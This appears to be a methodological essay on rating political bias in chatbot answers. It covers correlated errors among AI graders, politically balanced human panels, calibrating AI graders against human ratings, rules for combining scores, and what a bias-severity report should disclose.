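A well-chosen panel can keep its members' shared political lean small, but it still needs an anchor. Panel size is the easiest feature to change, but it is often the least important.

### When extra raters stop helping

If raters make independent errors, averaging the scores of k raters divides the error variance by k. If their errors are correlated, averaging divides it by a smaller number, the effective number of raters:

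**effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average error correlation)**

The effective number of raters is k when the correlation between raters' errors is 0, and 1 when the correlation is 1, because every extra rater then repeats the first one's mistakes. For correlations in between, it can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, however large the panel.

A shared lean is one source of correlated errors. If a hundred raters like the liberal in the opening example each have a lean of 0.10 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.20, and they score equal numbers of left-favouring and right-favouring texts, the lean contributes 0.01 to each rater's error variance and the noise contributes 0.04. The correlation between two raters' errors is then 0.01/0.05, or 0.20. At that correlation, the average of the hundred raters' scores is only as accurate as the average from 4.8 such raters with independent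 errors.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effective number for nine AI graders from seven model families. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and a grader's answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority label. The average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine graders had an effective number of 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of graders with the same average correlation would have an effective number of only 2.6.

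The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member. If the graders had the same individual error rates but made their errors independently, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time.

Using different companies' models hardly helped. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, and a panel with one model per family was worth only 1.9 effective votes. Kohli estimates that human panels are worth 4.0 to 5.8, but those panels had ten members rather than nine, and the estimate is based on simulated draws from the pool of human labels.

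Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many independent raters a panel is worth when it rates political bias. The closest evidence comes from Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, who compared models' errors on political texts. For each pair of models, they divided the number of texts both got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. This overlap averaged 0.52 when models judged whether tweets were uncivil and 0.63 on a dataset about threats. Independent errors would have produced about 0.13 and 0.12. If the models had equal error rates, these overlaps imply error correlations of roughly 0.6 and 0.7. A panel of five would then be worth about 1.5 independent raters on the incivility task and 1.3 on the threat dataset. The 1.5 may be a little low, because two of the five raters were the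 same model with different prompts.

An older kind of model, trained on human labels for each task, made errors that differed more from those of the other models. All five language models misclassified 298 of the tweets, and the older model classified 182 of those correctly. A majority vote of all six would still have been wrong on all 298, because the five language models would have outvoted the older one.

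Some of this overlap comes from the texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares 13 models with three trained coders on material from 14 political science papers and finds that the models disagreed with the coders mostly on texts where the coders also disagreed with each other. On those texts, an "error" that several models share may be a defensible reading.

Bias ratings also have no agreed correct score to measure errors against. If a liberal panel supplies the reference, any lean the AI graders share with that panel won't count as error, and the estimate of the effective number of independent graders will be too high.

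### What each design does to the average lean

| Design | The panel's average lean |
|---|---|
| One AI grader | That grader's own lean |
| AI graders from several companies | The average of their leans, including any lean they share |
| Models given opposed personas | The midpoint between two simulated partisans |
| Politically balanced human panel | The midpoint between the two camps' average leans |
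| AI graders calibrated on a balanced human subsample | About the same as the human panel's, if each side's texts get their own correction |

The first design is cheap and still common. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) used GPT-4o to score news segments from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). On 250 segments, the model's scores correlated at 0.92 with the ratings of three trained research assistants. That is impressive, but the researchers had picked segments from across the whole range, which raises a correlation. A correlation also can't reveal a constant shift to one side.

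Adding graders from other companies averages out the models' individual biases but not a bias they share, even when the researcher picks graders for their contrasting politics, as Khetan and Khetan did. In *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, Gara (2026) had nine models from eight laboratories place Middle Eastern and North African parties on political scales. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.86, and American and Chinese models disagreed with each other only slightly more than with models from their own country. Gara stresses that this agreement can't rule out a bias common to all nine. In a small pilot, giving one model source documents moved its scores by an average of 3.7 points on a 21-point scale, more than the typical gap of about two points between models. Giving a panel better evidence may therefore improve it more than adding a tenth model.

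Models can also share errors unrelated to left and right. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports that all the models tested on political stance softened strong judgments towards neutral. A panel of such models would underestimate the bias of the most slanted texts, however many models it had.

Opposed personas would probably cost less than a balanced panel, and their leans would partly cancel, but the midpoint between a simulated liberal and a simulated conservative could still be well off centre. The persona experiments can't rule this out because they included no real partisans for comparison. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) argues that models can estimate a group's average judgment more easily than an individual's. If so, a developer would do better to ask a model what score conservatives would give on average than to have it play a conservative. The developer would still have to check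 the result of either method against scores from real conservatives.

Calibration uses people more economically. A balanced human panel rates a random subsample, an AI grader rates everything, and the subsample shows how to correct the rest. For yes-or-no verdicts, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard correction, which in terms of bias is:

**corrected share of biased answers = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

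Sensitivity is the share of biased answers that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of unbiased answers that it passes. Here "biased" means that the human panel called the answer biased. In an invented example, a grader is harsher on right-favouring answers:

| Answers | Flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-favouring | 28% | 0.80 | 0.85 | 20% |
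| Left-favouring | 16% | 0.60 | 0.95 | 20% |

The separate corrections remove a false gap of 12 percentage points. A single correction for all the answers, using the average sensitivity of 0.70 and specificity of 0.90, would have widened the gap to 20 points (30% versus 10%).

The corrected figures take on the human panel's lean and are less precise than the raw ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that they become unstable when the human-rated subsample is small. They are also unstable when the grader is barely better than chance, because the formula's denominator is then close to zero. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found that combining several models recovered much of the precision lost in the correction. This is probably the best use for additional AI graders, with human ratings determining the average and the models reducing the noise around it.

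### Politically balanced crowds

The best-known test of a balanced panel is *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), which used 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article. Separately, 1,128 Americans each rated the accuracy of 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening lines. The researchers then averaged these ratings in groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

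The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62. When the raters could see the publisher's name, the average rating from eight laypeople correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, and the average from 22 laypeople correlated with it at 0.66. Allen and colleagues conclude that a small balanced crowd can match the fact-checkers.

That comparison slightly overstates the crowd's performance, because an average of three fact-checkers is less noisy than any one of them. A fourth fact-checker who agreed with the others as much as they agreed with each other would correlate with their average at about 0.72. The crowd was a little worse than that, which is still impressive for people who had not opened the article. Ten ratings cost about $0.90 per article.

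Crowds of Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than crowds of Republicans did. But at 26 raters, an all-Democratic crowd was not significantly better than a balanced one, so balancing the crowd sacrificed little accuracy. In later work on whole news sites, balanced groups' ratings of quality correlate very highly with those of professional fact-checkers, according to *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*.

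Allen and colleagues think it likely that partisan bias is roughly symmetric and so cancels in a balanced crowd, but their correlations don't test this. With the leans in the opening example (+0.10 for the liberal and −0.15 for the conservative), a panel would need six liberals for every four conservatives to have an average lean of zero.

Balanced panels also work best when the members don't know one another's politics. In *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation is Limited*, Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) had 432 people write notes correcting misleading posts, first alone and then in pairs. Experts scored the notes from 0 to 10. Working in pairs raised the scores by 0.76 points when partners didn't know each other's party and by 0.16 when they did. Mixed pairs improved more than Republican pairs on Republican posts, but the pair's party makeup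 made no difference on Democratic posts. The study tested note writing rather than bias scoring, and the improvement may partly reflect a second attempt. Still, the result suggests that raters who discuss disputed answers should score them alone first and not reveal their party.

### Jury learning and what followed

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon and colleagues (2022) proposed choosing the panel after collecting the ratings. They trained a model to predict how each rater in a large toxicity dataset would rate any new comment. A developer decides how to divide the seats on a 12-person jury, for example six women and six men, or four liberals, four independents and four conservatives. The system draws matching raters from the dataset, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with new draws and reports the median of the averages.

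Sixteen moderators of online communities designed juries this way, and their choices changed 14% of the verdicts. They gave non-white and non-binary people a far larger share of seats than those groups had in the original dataset, while the juries' shares of liberals and conservatives were not significantly different from the dataset's. The result therefore shows that the make-up of a panel matters, but it isn't evidence about party balance.

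The study also suggests that party members are not interchangeable. On a five-point scale, a model that ignored who was rating missed individual ratings by 0.90 points on average. Using only raters' groups reduced the error to 0.81, and using their individual identities reduced it to 0.61. Later research mostly agrees that groups are a weak guide. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports that models usually predict ratings better from annotators' identities than from their demographic traits. However, *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) finds that combinations of traits explain a substantial part of the variation, even though single traits may not. A panel therefore needs several real people from each camp. If ratings within a camp have a standard deviation of 0.20, the average of about 16 raters will fall within 0.10 of the camp's true average 95% of the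 time.

### Ways of combining scores

Suppose seven liberals and three conservatives score a chatbot's answer on abortion for political bias, from 0 to 1. The liberals give it 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.30, and the conservatives give it 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. The developer calls a score below 0.20 unbiased, 0.20 to 0.39 slightly biased, 0.40 to 0.59 moderately biased, and anything higher severely biased.

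| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.15 | Unbiased |
| Majority vote | Six of ten say "unbiased" | Unbiased |
| Mean | 0.345 | Slightly biased |
| Equal weight per camp | 0.475 | Moderately biased |
| Lower of the two camps' approval | 0.80 | Severely biased |
| Separate reporting | Liberals 0.15, conservatives 0.80 | No single verdict |

The ten scores support four different verdicts, so a developer who picks the rule after seeing them can pick the verdict too.

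The median is popular because one wild score can't move it. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used it to combine three AI graders, while Fu and colleagues used the mean. But on a panel split by politics, the median falls within the larger camp's range of scores. The conservatives could all have given 0.30, and the median would still be 0.15. The median can also be unstable when the camps are nearly equal. When Gara's nine models rated the stance of Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the movement that took power in Syria, towards the regime, five gave −9 or −10 and four gave +7 to +8. They agreed on the facts but differed on whether "the regime" meant the old government or the new one. The median is −9 and would jump to at least +7 if one of the five switched to the other reading and scored like the four. The mean is about −2, a score no model gave.

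Majority voting has the same weakness as the median, and the effect can be large. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) used real ratings to simulate teams of moderators and measured how much the teams removed of the toxicity each group perceived. When one team member decided each comment, lesbian, gay and bisexual users got less protection than others until they made up about 40% of the team. When a majority of five decided, that threshold rose to about 70%. The 70% figure relies partly on estimated votes, because few comments had enough real ones.

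Giving each camp equal weight means averaging the scores within each camp, then averaging the two results. *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter* combines 970 Americans' ratings of news sites this way. The method corrects for a lopsided panel and adds only a little noise. If each score in the example has noise with a standard deviation of 0.20, the combined score has a standard error of 0.069, compared with 0.063 for the plain mean. But only three conservatives would still represent half the public, and a different three might have given quite different scores.

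A panel can judge an answer by its harsher critics, using the lower of the two camps' approval scores or, on a severity scale, the higher camp average. Like maximum equal approval, this stops a developer from pleasing one side at the other's expense. But it also gives each camp a veto, which rewards exaggeration. Community Notes, by contrast, acts only when people with different viewpoints find a correction helpful. Applied to severity, that approach would count only the bias that both camps see, which is 0.15 here.

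Reporting each camp's score separately loses the least information, but an agency that sets a maximum bias score needs a single number. Giving each camp equal weight is probably the best default for that number, provided the two camp averages appear beside it. Without them, readers can't tell whether a score of 0.475 came from two camps that both gave about 0.475 or from two that gave very different scores.

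### The case against balancing by party

One objection to a two-party panel is that it leaves out part of the public. For *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025), researchers had at least three Democrats and three Republicans rate each note, and excluded anyone who described themselves as politically neutral. Independents are also more than a midpoint between the parties. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023) describes a panel with at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six independents for each YouTube comment. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues analysed the ratings in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) and found that independents agreed more than either party did, both among themselves and with everyone else.

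Adding independents as a third group answers part of this objection, but it doesn't help small groups with distinctive standards. In Chen and Lee's simulations, Black users got the least protection of any racial group even when the team matched the US population. Adding independents also doesn't settle how to balance a panel in a country with six parties. Party balance is best understood as a check for one kind of lean, the partisan kind, which a bias rating has special reason to avoid.

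A more serious objection to balance is that if one camp is wrong about a fact, giving it half the weight pulls the score away from the truth. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that very conservative crowd workers gave lower-quality judgments of claims about COVID-19, so balance would have made the scores less accurate in that case.

Balanced raters don't have to produce balanced results. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) examined Community Notes on X, where a note needs support from both sides to be rated helpful. Of the posts with notes rated helpful, 13,658 still came from Republicans and 5,911 from Democrats, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. Republicans did not post more than Democrats in the study's sample of X, so posting volume doesn't explain the difference. Users chose which posts to challenge, so the ratio isn't an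 exact measure of who misleads more.

When an answer correctly says that a popular belief is false, raters from the camp that holds the belief may call the answer biased, and under equal weighting their ratings will count as much as anyone else's. Developers can reduce this problem by having specialists score factual accuracy separately and asking the balanced panel only about slant. This works better for clear falsehoods than for disputed emphasis.

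Trained experts may also do better than a balanced public. For *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE*, Spinde, Plank and colleagues (2022) had eight trained annotators relabel the 1,700 news sentences from the earlier MBIC dataset. Alpha rose from 0.21 among the original crowd workers to 0.39, and the share of sentences labelled biased fell from 60% to 44%.

The experts were master's students who had studied detailed guidelines and discussed their labels every week for the first three weeks. This training should raise agreement even if it doesn't make the labels more valid. The researchers told the students to take a politically neutral viewpoint, but acknowledge in a footnote that they can't guarantee full neutrality. The students labeled a smaller share of sentences as biased than the crowd did, but this doesn't show which group was right, since the crowd may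 have been too strict or the students too lenient.

The context raters see may matter as much as their expertise. For *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026), annotators with a written manual judged single facts alongside accounts of the same event from other political stances, and reached a kappa of 0.458. That figure isn't directly comparable with BABE's 0.39, because this version of kappa uses the same chance agreement however common each label is, and the figure excludes facts that any annotator had marked as already covered.

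A panel can be both expert and politically balanced. A developer can recruit equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, train both groups with the same manual and compare their scores afterwards. If the gap between the groups shrinks after training, some of the original gap came from confusion about the task.

### What a severity report should disclose

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend that researchers who label texts with language models publish their code, prompts, codebooks, training data and trained models. A report of bias severity also needs information about the raters. The entries below are invented, and describe a study in which people and an AI grader score mirror-image pairs from 0 to 1:

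| Item | Example of an adequate entry |
|---|---|
| Raters' politics | 20 liberals and 20 conservatives, by self-description, from a national survey panel; one AI grader, with its exact version and prompt |
| Results by camp | Liberals: 0.20 for left-favouring answers, 0.38 for right-favouring. Conservatives: 0.46 and 0.20. AI grader: 0.25 and 0.33 |
| Strictness | Average over all answers: liberals 0.29, conservatives 0.33, AI grader 0.29 |
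| Lean | Half the gap between the sides: liberals +0.09, conservatives −0.13, AI grader +0.04 |
| Anchor | Mirror-image pairs, assumed equally biased. With the midpoint of the two camps as zero instead, the AI grader's lean is +0.06 |
| Combining rule | Equal weight per camp, chosen before scoring: 0.33 for left-favouring answers, 0.29 for right-favouring |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval for the AI grader's lean: +0.01 to +0.07, allowing for the choice of texts and prompts |

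Readers can use these entries to recalculate the combined scores under a rule other than equal weighting, and to check how much the result depends on the anchor.
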